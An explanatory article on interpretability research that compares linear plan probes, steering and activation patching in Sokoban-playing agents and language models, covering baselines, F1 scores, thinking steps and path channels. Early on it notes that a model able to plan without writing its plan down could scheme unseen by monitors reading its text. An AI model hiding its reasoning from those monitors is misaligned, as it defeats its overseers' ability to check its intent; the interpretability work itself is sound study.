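# Plan probes in Sokoban agents and in language models: do they find the same thing?

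## What is a plan probe, and what counts as an internal plan?

A neural network that plays a game or writes text produces its output in steps, each a single move or fragment of a word. A plan probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers inside such a network to predict a step the network has not yet taken. If the prediction succeeds, the network already contained information about that step. Researchers disagree about what more is needed for that information to count as a plan.

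Researchers have looked for internal plans in two very different kinds of network. One is a small agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The other is the large language model, which writes text by predicting what comes next. The language models in these studies are Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and openly available models of up to about 70 billion parameters, so the findings are not direct evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Part of the interest comes from AI safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model able to plan without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people who monitor its text.

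### Hidden states

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes boxes by walking into them and cannot pull them, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. It learned by trial and error, with a small penalty for every step, a bonus for each box on a target and a large bonus for finishing. The agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of the game in which to try out moves. Its architecture, Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), comes from a 2019 study by Guez and colleagues. It carries a memory from one move to the next and updates that memory in three internal passes, or ticks, before each move.

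This memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers. The network computes each square's numbers mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. Such a list of numbers, at one layer and one place, is a hidden state. Because of this layout, a researcher can test what the 32 numbers at a single square predict about that square's future. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a very similar agent and read 192 numbers per square, because they combined the three layers and the two kinds of memory in each layer.

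A language model has no board, so researchers look for plans at positions in the text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each layer has one hidden state per token, often several thousand numbers long. The state at one token can include information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. In work on rhyming couplets, researchers look mainly at the line break after the first line, when the model has read the word it must rhyme with but has not written any of the second line.

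### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio, whose work of 2017 *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) counts as an influential early example, used the word "probe" for linear classifiers that they trained on a network's layers without altering the network itself. The recipe has changed little. Researchers run the network many times, store its hidden states, attach a label to each one, and fit a classifier that computes a score, or logit, for every possible label:

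logit for class k = w_k · h + b_k

Here h is the hidden state and w_k is a list of weights for class k, the same length as h. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The constant b_k shifts the result (Bush and colleagues leave it out). The probe predicts the class with the highest logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (2, −1). If the class LEFT has weights (1.5, −1) and constant 0, its logit is 4. If the class NEVER has weights (0.5, 1) and constant 1, its logit is 1. With only these two classes, softmax gives LEFT a probability of about 95%.

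This is a plan probe because its labels describe later events. Bush and colleagues label each square with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT, or NEVER if no box will leave that square again before the level ends. A second set of labels does the same for the agent's next step onto the square. Researchers can fill in these labels only after the game is over. For language models, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses the word that ends the second line of a couplet as the label and all the tokens in the model's vocabulary as the classes. The look-ahead distance is the number of moves or tokens between the hidden state and the labeled event.

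Researchers keep the probe simple because a more flexible classifier might memorise the labels or compute the answer itself, and a good score would then reflect the classifier's ability and not the network's. The smallest probe that Bush and colleagues use has 160 weights, 32 for each of five classes. A linear probe tests only whether information is linearly decodable, so it can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly.

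### Baselines and scores

A probe's score means little by itself, because a classifier may be able to make some of the same predictions from the input alone. In Sokoban, for example, a box can never leave a corner square, and a classifier can learn this from the board without using the network. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes on the raw board, and only the margin above this baseline counts as evidence about the network. For text, Ma and Rui compare their probes with a unigram model, which predicts tokens only from how common they are. On ordinary prose, their probes fell to the unigram model's level at a look-ahead distance of eight tokens.

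The agent will never again step onto most squares of a typical board, so a classifier that always answers NEVER would be right most of the time but useless. The F1 score guards against this by combining precision P (the share of the probe's predictions of a class that are correct) with recall R (the share of squares in that class that the probe finds) as 2PR/(P + R). For the agent's own steps, the raw-board baseline of Bush and colleagues had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of almost 1 on NEVER, which gives an F1 of 0.90. Its F1 was zero on UP, DOWN and LEFT, and 0.23 on RIGHT. Macro F1 averages the classes with equal weight, which gives the baseline only about 0.23.

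Requiring a probe to predict the exact word is a strict test, because the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Ma and Rui report top-5 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right token is among the five with the highest logits. This measure is lenient, since a correct fifth guess counts as much as a correct first guess. They also report how often the probe's guess rhymes correctly according to a pronouncing dictionary.

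### Why a readable future is not enough

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued much of the information present in networks, but adds that researchers still have to consider carefully what the presence of information allows them to conclude. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of the coming numbers from the model's hidden state, yet the model only needs to add two at each step. The probe would succeed because the hidden state contains the current number, which determines the later ones.

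A network can also hold information that it never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. At the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the image patches that contained the objects, but those states did not influence the model's answer. At middle layers, the same patches did influence the answer, although probes read them poorly. A probe's weights also don't reliably show which parts of a network affect its behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements and found that the components that best matched its weights were not reliably the ones that drove the language model's behaviour.

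The remedy is an intervention: researchers change the hidden state during a run and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. One form is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden state. Bush and colleagues add the probe's own weights for a class to the numbers at one square, g′ = g + w_k, so that adding the vector for RIGHT where a box stands should make the agent push that box to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues instead look for the smallest change that lifts the chosen logit to a set level α:

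h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²

where p is the probe's weight vector and |p| its length. For probes with several directions as classes they also set the competing logits to zero. The level needs tuning: too high a value can make the agent act at random, and too low a value may do nothing. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steer language models without any probe. They average the hidden states over first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", and add 1.5 times the difference at a single token.

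Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run of the same network. Ma and Rui run a model on two first lines that call for different rhymes, then put a hidden state from one run into the other at the same layer and position. If the second line switches to the other rhyme, the model was using what that state contained. Interventions need baselines as much as probes do, because any large enough disturbance will change what a network does. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues repeat their steering with random vectors of similar size.

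A probe can predict a model's output from information that the model may not use to produce it. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the opening sentence of a short story and asked for a next sentence that introduces a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, a small non-linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal with a macro F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that token's states at all layers at once with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched this way, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. They note that the choice may depend on several features, which an experimenter would have to change together.

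Even a successful intervention can leave open whether a representation is a plan. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", another of Hanna and Ameisen's examples, a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" either way, because that word can be predicted without knowing the capital. So the early representation produces "Austin" but doesn't affect the word before it. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the right choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows.

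### Three definitions

Three groups have written down what they would accept as a plan or as planning.

| | What the plan consists of | What the network must do |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | a sequence of potential future actions | form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose actions under their influence |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | a sequence of future actions | hold the plan where a simple model can extract it, and behave differently when someone edits it |
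| Hanna and Ameisen | a later token or concept | write that token because of an early representation (forward planning), and write a context that suits it for the same reason (backward planning) |

Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan that meets their conditions "causally represented". They distinguish this from search, which they define as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. An agent could follow a causally represented plan that it reached by learned rules of thumb, without considering alternatives. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it evaluates its plans. They take this requirement from neuroscience and from research on agents that have a model of their world, but they relax it to let the agent predict consequences by any method. Part of the disagreement over Sokoban is therefore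 about terminology. Bush and colleagues describe something that resembles search, while Taufeeque and colleagues report, with low confidence, that they found none in closely related agents.

Hanna and Ameisen don't require a model to evaluate alternatives, but they add a requirement about the words leading up to the planned word. In Sokoban, the intermediate steps are the plan itself, whereas a sentence can reach its last word through many sequences of words, most of which don't depend on what that word will be.

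Papers on planning use some of the same terms differently. Maar and colleagues also speak of forward and backward planning, but their forward planning requires only an early representation that encodes properties of the later word. They require a causal role only for planning they call "successful". Ma and Rui make the same distinction, using "planning-compatible" for what a probe detects and "causally active" for what patching confirms. Bush and colleagues use "backward" to describe how the agent seems to build a box's path square by square from the target towards the box. "Extension from the target" is a safer name for that.

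### Four tests

Put together, the definitions yield four tests that apply to both kinds of network.

1. A probe on the hidden state predicts a later step better than a suitable baseline does.
2. Changing what the hidden state represents changes that later step in the predicted way.
3. The same representation also shapes the steps in between, so that they lead up to the later one.
4. Before it acts, the network compares alternatives, or replaces a poor candidate with a better one.

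The 0, 2, 4, 6 model passes test 1 without planning anything. The Austin representation passes test 2 but fails test 3. A causally represented plan must pass tests 1 and 2. Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires tests 2 and 3, and Bush and colleagues' definition requires tests 1, 2 and 4.

If researchers steer a model towards a new rhyme and the middle of the line changes, the model has not necessarily passed test 3, since almost any disturbance will alter some words. The new middle must also make the new ending more likely than the old middle did.

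In the weak form of Test 4, Bush and colleagues accept that a network evaluates plans if it avoids or improves a bad one, which it could do by overwriting one plan with another. The strong form is search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, which requires several candidate plans and some measure of their worth. In one level, their probe first predicted that a box would go down and right, and later predicted another route, which the agent took. They found no sign that the network held both plans at the same time or assigned a value to either.

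## What can be read in advance from a Sokoban agent?

Linear probes can read most of the Sokoban agent's future box pushes from its hidden state, some of them 50 moves ahead. They read less at the start of a level and more as the network keeps computing. The exact information they read depends on the rules of the puzzle and on how the agent lays out its memory.

### The puzzle and the agent

On each step the player moves one square up, down, left or right, and a push moves a box one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. To change a box's direction, the player has to walk round it. A push can ruin a level even if the box doesn't end up in a corner. A box against the board's outer wall can only slide along that wall, so the level becomes unsolvable unless there is a free target there. A box in a narrow corridor may cut the player off from everything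 behind it.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network with no planning machinery could learn to behave like a planner. Earlier designs had copied the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a search tree, into the network. The DRC agent uses only standard parts. Each of its three layers is a convolutional LSTM: "convolutional" means that the layer applies the same weights to every 3×3 patch of the board, and an LSTM is a memory with learned gates that control how much it keeps and how much it overwrites. One tick runs through all three layers, so the three ticks before a move amount to:

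s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Here i_t is an encoding of the current board, s_{t−1} is the memory left over from the previous move, and f is one tick. The board input is the same at every tick, so the extra ticks add computation but no new information.

A 3×3 convolution moves information only one square, so every layer also receives averages and maximum values over the whole board, which lets information travel faster. A final network then combines all the squares and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

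After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99% of unseen levels. A large ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96%. An agent that simulates moves with a model of the game solved 84% when Guez and colleagues re-ran it, though its designers had reported 90%. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to handle new levels, learn from little data and improve with more computing time. The DRC agent did all three, but its behaviour cannot show what it computes while solving a level.

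The same team released the three grades of levels that later studies use. "Unfiltered" levels come straight from a generator. "Medium" levels are those that a small DRC agent failed to solve in ten attempts, and "hard" levels are those that a stronger DRC agent also failed to solve in ten attempts.

### A label for every square

Bush and colleagues label each square with two directions. The *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the *agent approach direction* is the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square.

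A small example level has one box and one target. Its columns are a to d from left to right, and its rows are 1 to 3 from top to bottom. The agent starts on a2, the box is on b2, and the target is d3. Squares c2, d2, c1 and d1 are empty, and everything else is wall. The agent steps right twice, pushing the box to d2. To get above the box, it goes up to c1 and right to d1. It then steps down to d2, pushing the box onto the target.

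| Square | Box push direction at the start | Box push direction after the first push | Agent approach direction at the start | Agent approach direction after the first push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER |
| b2 | RIGHT | NEVER | RIGHT | NEVER |
| c2 | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| d2 | DOWN | DOWN | DOWN | DOWN |
| c1 | NEVER | NEVER | UP | UP |
| d1 | NEVER | NEVER | RIGHT | RIGHT |
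| d3 | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER |

Wall squares are always labeled NEVER. The first push changes only the label of b2, because the agent has now used that square and will not return to it. You can recover the box's whole route by starting at the box and following the box labels from square to square.

The labels don't include timing, however. With four boxes on the board, they show where each box will go but not which one the agent will push first. If two boxes will cross the same square, the labels record only the first crossing. They also record what the agent does even when it is a mistake, so if the agent is about to make the level unsolvable, a good probe will predict that push.

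Bush and colleagues also checked whether the agent stores a list of its upcoming actions, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to read a whole layer at once and predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so the agent does not seem to store such a list, at least not in linear form.

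They also reversed the labels, to the direction in which the agent will leave a square and the direction in which a box will arrive on it. With single-square probes, the agent's movements were then moderately harder to read and the boxes' movements slightly harder. The original labels suit the rules better, since the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

### How much the probes recover

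To train the probes, Bush and colleagues ran their agent for 3,000 episodes, about 107,000 steps, and tested them on another 1,000 episodes. Their agent had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. They fitted a separate probe to each layer, using the memory after the third tick of a move. The probes with 160 weights are 1×1 probes, which read only the square in question. A 3×3 probe also reads the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. The baseline probes read the board itself through the same windows. Averaging the published scores for the five classes gives these macro F1 values:

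| Input to the probe | Agent approach, 1×1 | Agent approach, 3×3 | Box push, 1×1 | Box push, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board only | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The wider window doubles the baseline's score but adds only 0.01 to 0.08 to the scores on the agent's layers. Patches of 5×5 and 7×7 squares gave the same pattern. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores what will happen on a square at the matching place in its memory.

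The 1×1 baseline is a weak comparison because its input is only the contents of a single square, without the locations of the targets. Its low score shows that the network has brought information from elsewhere on the board to that square, but not that doing so required a plan. Better evidence of a plan is that the probe's arrows usually join into routes from particular boxes to particular targets, even though it classifies each square separately.

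The routes contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle. These are much more common in the agent's own path than in the boxes' paths, and most occur where the agent walks without pushing anything. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent works out the box routes and then fits its own walking around them.

Taufeeque and colleagues used similar labels on a harder test. They trained their agent for two billion steps and collected its hidden states on hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then. Their probes reached F1 scores (out of 100) of 86.4 for box directions and 72.3 for agent directions. Probes for which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next reached 74.2 and 54.3. These scores are not comparable with the macro F1 scores above, because the levels differ and the F1 calculation pools all the classes.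 But here too, box directions were easier to read than agent directions. Interventions with the box-direction probe also changed the agent's moves far more often than interventions with the agent-direction probe.

Fifty steps before a box moved, the probe predicted the move correctly over 90% of the time. This figure comes only from long episodes, since the median solution in the unfiltered training set takes 30 steps. It also covers only moves that the agent went on to make, so it does not count arrows on squares where no box ever went as errors. Even so, a probe could hardly score this well if the agent decided its route a few moves at a time.

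### Reading the agent while it thinks

A thinking step shows the agent the same board again and discards its move. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five such steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after every tick. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels in all three layers. Since the board did not change, the improvement must have come from the agent's own computation. Taufeeque and colleagues saw their F1 score rise in the same way, while the chains of arrows starting from the boxes grew longer.

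Thinking steps also help the agent solve levels. Guez and colleagues found a gain of about 5% on medium levels, but none for a network with an ordinary LSTM, whose memory is not laid out like the board. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, and the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that the agent solved only after more thinking tended to have longer optimal solutions.

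Much of the gain from thinking steps comes from avoiding hasty pushes. When the agent failed a level without thinking steps but solved it with six, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in the failed attempt. Bush and colleagues built levels to provoke this mistake. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate bonus but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of these levels without thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if information about the far end has to travel back to the entrance, although the two teams disagree on whether the process amounts to search.

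More thinking isn't always better. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level that their agent solved with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. In another level, thinking led the agent to take a longer route.

### Pacing

Left to itself, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to where it started. It still does this after two billion steps of training, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training favours circling because the agent they studied cannot choose to stand still, and circling gives it extra ticks of computation before it risks an irreversible push.

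They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most of the cycles began within the first five steps. On hard levels, they used the box probe to compare steps inside cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes. The F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% in the other episodes, so the agent tended to circle when its plan was poor. During cycles the score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere, and the number of squares with a predicted push grew by 2.03 per step, compared with 1.37. The two distributions overlap, and some cycles may be accidents.

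Two experiments test the explanation more directly. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In the other experiment, they replaced a cycle the agent was about to begin with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as it had without the replacement for at least 30 steps.

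They also trained new agents that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty, the more often the agents stood still instead of circling, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60% as the penalty shrank, which they treat as a minor drop.

The paper calls most of the cycles "deliberate", but this does not imply that the agent keeps track of its pacing. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0, against 12.8 for always answering yes.

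### When the readable plan appears in training

If the agent uses the readable plan when it thinks, the plan and the benefit from thinking should appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved their agent every million steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each saved version, since the labels depend on how that version plays. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each version could solve only with five thinking steps. Versions with higher probe scores also gained more from thinking.

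Both quantities could grow because the agent is getting better at the game, so this correlation is modest evidence. A closer comparison uses the improvement in the probe's score between the first and the fifteenth extra tick. Versions of the agent whose readable plan improved more over those ticks also solved more extra levels when given time to think. This ties the benefit of thinking to changes in the plan itself, though it is still a correlation.

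Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar timeline. In their agent, most of the benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, and the benefit grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the agent was learning when to pace, and so gained less from forced thinking steps.

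### Other networks and another game

The two teams trained their agents separately, and the agreement between their results shows that the finding holds for a new training run, longer training and harder levels. The replication is not fully independent, because the teams share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted some of their labels from Bush and colleagues.

Both teams also studied other sizes of DRC agent. Bush and colleagues found readable plans in an agent with one layer and nine ticks per move, and in one with nine layers and a single tick. In the nine-layer agent, box information was clear only in layers 6 to 8, and information about the agent's own path only in layers 8 and 9. With five thinking steps, this agent solved an extra 5.3% of medium levels, while the one-layer, nine-tick agent gained 0.8%. Taufeeque and colleagues probed the smallest version,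 with one layer and one tick, and obtained an F1 of 72.3 for box directions. The probe predicted the near future well and the distant future less well. This agent also paced in cycles, and extra thinking removed about 60% of them.

A ResNet is a stronger check because it carries no memory from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box probe jointly on all the layers of a nine-block ResNet and got an F1 of 84.5, with 80% of moves readable 50 steps ahead. The best single layer reached only 63.9, which suggests that different layers hold different parts of the plan. The score did not rise during the episode, since the network recomputes everything at each move.

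Bush and colleagues probed a ResNet with 24 blocks and found that its box readings improved up to about the tenth block and its agent readings up to about the sixteenth. A network can therefore hold a readable plan without recurrence, but it needs memory to improve that plan over several steps. A readable plan also does not mean strong play, since the nine-block ResNet solved 59% of medium levels and the DRC agent solved 77%.

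The evidence outside Sokoban is much more limited. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They first probed for agent approach direction, which had worked in Sokoban, and found little sign of it. After some experimentation they could read a version that covers only the next 16 steps. A 1×1 probe could predict which squares the agent would visit in that time, but the direction of travel was much easier to read from a 3×3 patch than from a single square, so it is unclear what the agent stores at each square.

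The arrows often led to a nearby power pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. Bush and colleagues think their labels only correlate with whatever concepts the agent actually uses to plan. They call the results very preliminary, and they chose the working label after seeing the first one fail. That failure still helps show that a label such as "the next time, before the level ends" suits Sokoban unusually well, because nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it and a level has a definite end.

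## How does the Sokoban agent build and use its plan?

The agent acts on the plan that probes read from its hidden state. When researchers edit that plan during play, the agent's moves follow the edit, though less reliably on hard levels than on levels built for the test. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced the plan to particular parts of the network's memory and explained much of how the network builds it. The network extends paths from the boxes and from the targets, and erases paths that walls block. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger one wins. Researchers still disagree about whether this amounts to search.

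### Forcing a detour

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. They tried to make it take the long one by adding the probe's weight vectors to its memory while it played.

In the "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets lie in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. In the "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth box to its target by a short route or a long one. Each type began as 25 hand-drawn levels, which were reflected and rotated to get 200 of each type.

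Each edit added the vector for NEVER on the squares of the short route at every step. It also added the vector for the direction that starts the long route on one other square. For walking, that square was the first one on the long path, and for pushing, it was the one where the box stood. The edit dropped this second vector once the agent had stepped onto the square or pushed the box off it. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route.

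The table also gives the results for the random-vector baseline. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over five sets of vectors.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
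| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and some sets worked far better than others. This may be because the levels have only two routes, so any disturbance that spoils the short one can leave the agent on the long one. The result for box routes at layer 1 is therefore weak evidence, but at layer 3 the trained vectors succeeded about 20 times as often as the random ones.

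The edits also changed the plan on unedited squares. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the edit marked only the first square of the long route, but after four steps the probe decoded a plan along the rest of it.

### Steering on hard levels

An agent is easy to redirect in a level with two good routes, since it loses little by switching. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tested the same idea at ordinary moments in hard levels, using their more exact edit, which raises the logit only as far as α. Adding the probe's whole weight vector p always raises the logit by |p|², which may be too little on a square where the network strongly favours another direction, and too much elsewhere.

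Suppose the hidden state h is (1, 0) and p is (3, 4). The logit h·p is 3 and |p|² is 25, so adding p to h would raise the logit to 28. With α set to 8, the logit has to rise by 5, so the edit adds a fifth of p, which gives (1.6, 0.8) and a logit of 8. If the logit is already above α, the edit does nothing. In a search over values of α, 30 worked best for box directions and 10 for agent directions.

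The table shows how often the agent's action then changed as the edit required.

| What the edited probe predicts | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent fills next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The "best case" measure tries all three alternative directions at a position and counts a success if any of them works without an obvious deadlock. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the box edits seemed to fail mostly where the new push would have left the box stuck, for example against a wall it would later have to leave. The measure is easier to pass because each position gets three chances. On hard levels, an edit can usually send a box in at least one other direction, but a particular direction works only about half the time.

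The failures may occur because the network has other information about deadlocks that overrides the edited direction, or because the edit changes only the square where the box stands and leaves contradictory information on the others. Taufeeque and colleagues lean towards the second possibility, which would also explain why steering wears off. In a nearly empty level, they steered a box for four steps, and the agent followed the steered route. When they stopped at the fifth step, the agent found a shorter path and abandoned that route. Bush and colleagues renewed the NEVER vectors at every step, which may partly explain why their edits lasted for whole levels.

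The largest gap between the two sets of results concerns the agent's own steps, where success was at least 90% in one study and 7% in the other. Several differences in method contribute:

- In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the edits apply to squares where the agent walks without pushing anything. A sample of ordinary moves includes many pushes, and during a push the box's direction largely settles the agent's. The 2025 work confirmed that the agent-movement part of the memory matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box.
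- Bush and colleagues edited several squares repeatedly and scored the whole route. Taufeeque and colleagues scored single actions.
- The agents also differ, since the one that Taufeeque and colleagues studied had trained eight times as long.

Bush and colleagues trained and tested their probes on standard unfiltered levels, but ran their interventions on simple handmade ones. Taufeeque and colleagues give a further reason, that the probes were evaluated on simple toy levels, which is true only of the interventions. The criticism still applies there, because handmade levels can't show how often editing the plan would override the agent's choice in ordinary play.

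### Path channels

A probe combines many numbers into one score, so it doesn't show which of them encode the plan. To identify them, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the 2024 agent's memory by hand. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Any one of these numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map called a channel, so there are 96 channels in total.

Most of the channels could be read without a probe. Each path channel has an assigned direction, and its value is high on squares where a box or the agent will move in that direction. In the small example level from the previous section, the agent pushes a box right from b2 and c2 and then down from d2. An ideal box-right channel would be active on b2 and c2, and an ideal box-down channel on d2. Many of the real channels are shifted a square or two from the true position, so the researchers had to measure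 and correct the shift. In some channels the sign is reversed, so a strongly negative value marks the path.

The last column of the table shows how often editing a group of channels made the agent switch to an action the experimenters had chosen.

| Group | Channels | What the channels hold | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | where a box will move in one direction | 86.3% |
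| Agent movement | 10 | where the agent will move in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | a mixture of two or more directions | not reported |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | the agent's next move | 98.9% |
| Next action, on all squares | 4 | the same move, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Entities | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | not reported |
| No label | 21 | no clear pattern | not reported |

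The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The next-action channels feed the output almost directly, so anything that changes them will change the move, and their near-perfect scores are not evidence of planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the earlier probes found a "predictive, not causal" representation, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the path. For the agent's steps, the channels score 53.2% and the probe 20.7%. For boxes, the scores are much closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%, each with a margin of error of more than two points. The probe was also scored on hard levels, while the channels seem to have been tested on easier ones, so the box probe had evidently found most of the causal representation.

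To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's values from the board's current contents and the agent's future moves. For box channels, the correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.66, but it fell to 0.21 when the predictions used only the current contents.

Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others hold moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The probe's labels record only the first box to cross a square, but these channels can also represent a later one. Suppose the agent will push one box right across a square and later push another box down from the same square. The short-term channel for "right" is active there and blocks the short-term channel for "down", while the long-term channel for "down" keeps the second move. Once the first box has gone, the blocking stops and the second move passes into the short-term channel.

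The researchers then tested whether the agent needs this stored information. At each step, they set the previous values of a group of channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board. This removes what the channels remember but leaves their ability to respond to the current board. On medium levels, the solve rate dropped by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 others. Because the path group is larger, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate dropped by 41.3%. The test measures only how much the agent relies on memory. The next-action channels are among the 37 others, and zeroing their previous values has little effect because the network recomputes the next move at every step.

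### From plan to move

The network converts box routes into agent moves. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so the weights copy the box-down path into an agent-down channel and shift it one square up. The agent channels also extend their own paths to connect the agent to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square, partly by subtracting box moves from agent moves. Taking the maximum over the board copies the result to every square, and the final part of the network uses it to choose the move.

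This supports Bush and colleagues' suspicion that the agent plans the box routes first. After each move, the new position of the agent or box contributes to the path channels with the opposite sign, which deletes the step just taken.

### Growing a path from both ends

At every tick, the network recomputes each channel from a weighted sum over 3×3 patches. One of the gates that control the memory is:

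o = tanh(W_e ∗ e + W_1 ∗ h_below + W_2 ∗ h_prev + b)

Here e is the encoded board, h_below is the hidden state of the layer below, h_prev is the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick, and b is a constant. Each W is a set of 3×3 weights, called a kernel, and ∗ means applying it at every square. The other gates have the same form, except that two of them use a function that runs from 0 to 1 instead of tanh. Because researchers know which channels represent the path, they can tell from the kernels how each channel affects neighbouring squares.

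The encoder kernels start the paths. They respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and switch on a few squares leading away from a box and a few leading up to a target.

Extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. In the box-right channel, one kernel switches on the square to the right of an active square, which extends a path forward from a box. Another switches on the square to the left, which extends a path back from the target towards the box. In an idealised corridor with a box on square 1 and the target on square 5, the encoder marks square 1 as the start of a push to the right and square 4 as the last push onto the target. One round of extension fills in squares 2 and 3, completing the route. A 3×3 kernel can carry information only one square at a time, so starting from both ends roughly halves the time needed. The network also has several channels for each direction, spread over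 the layers, so a path can grow by several squares within one move. On a 20×20 level, paths had reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

Other kernels handle corners by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a path normally turns only when it can't continue straight.

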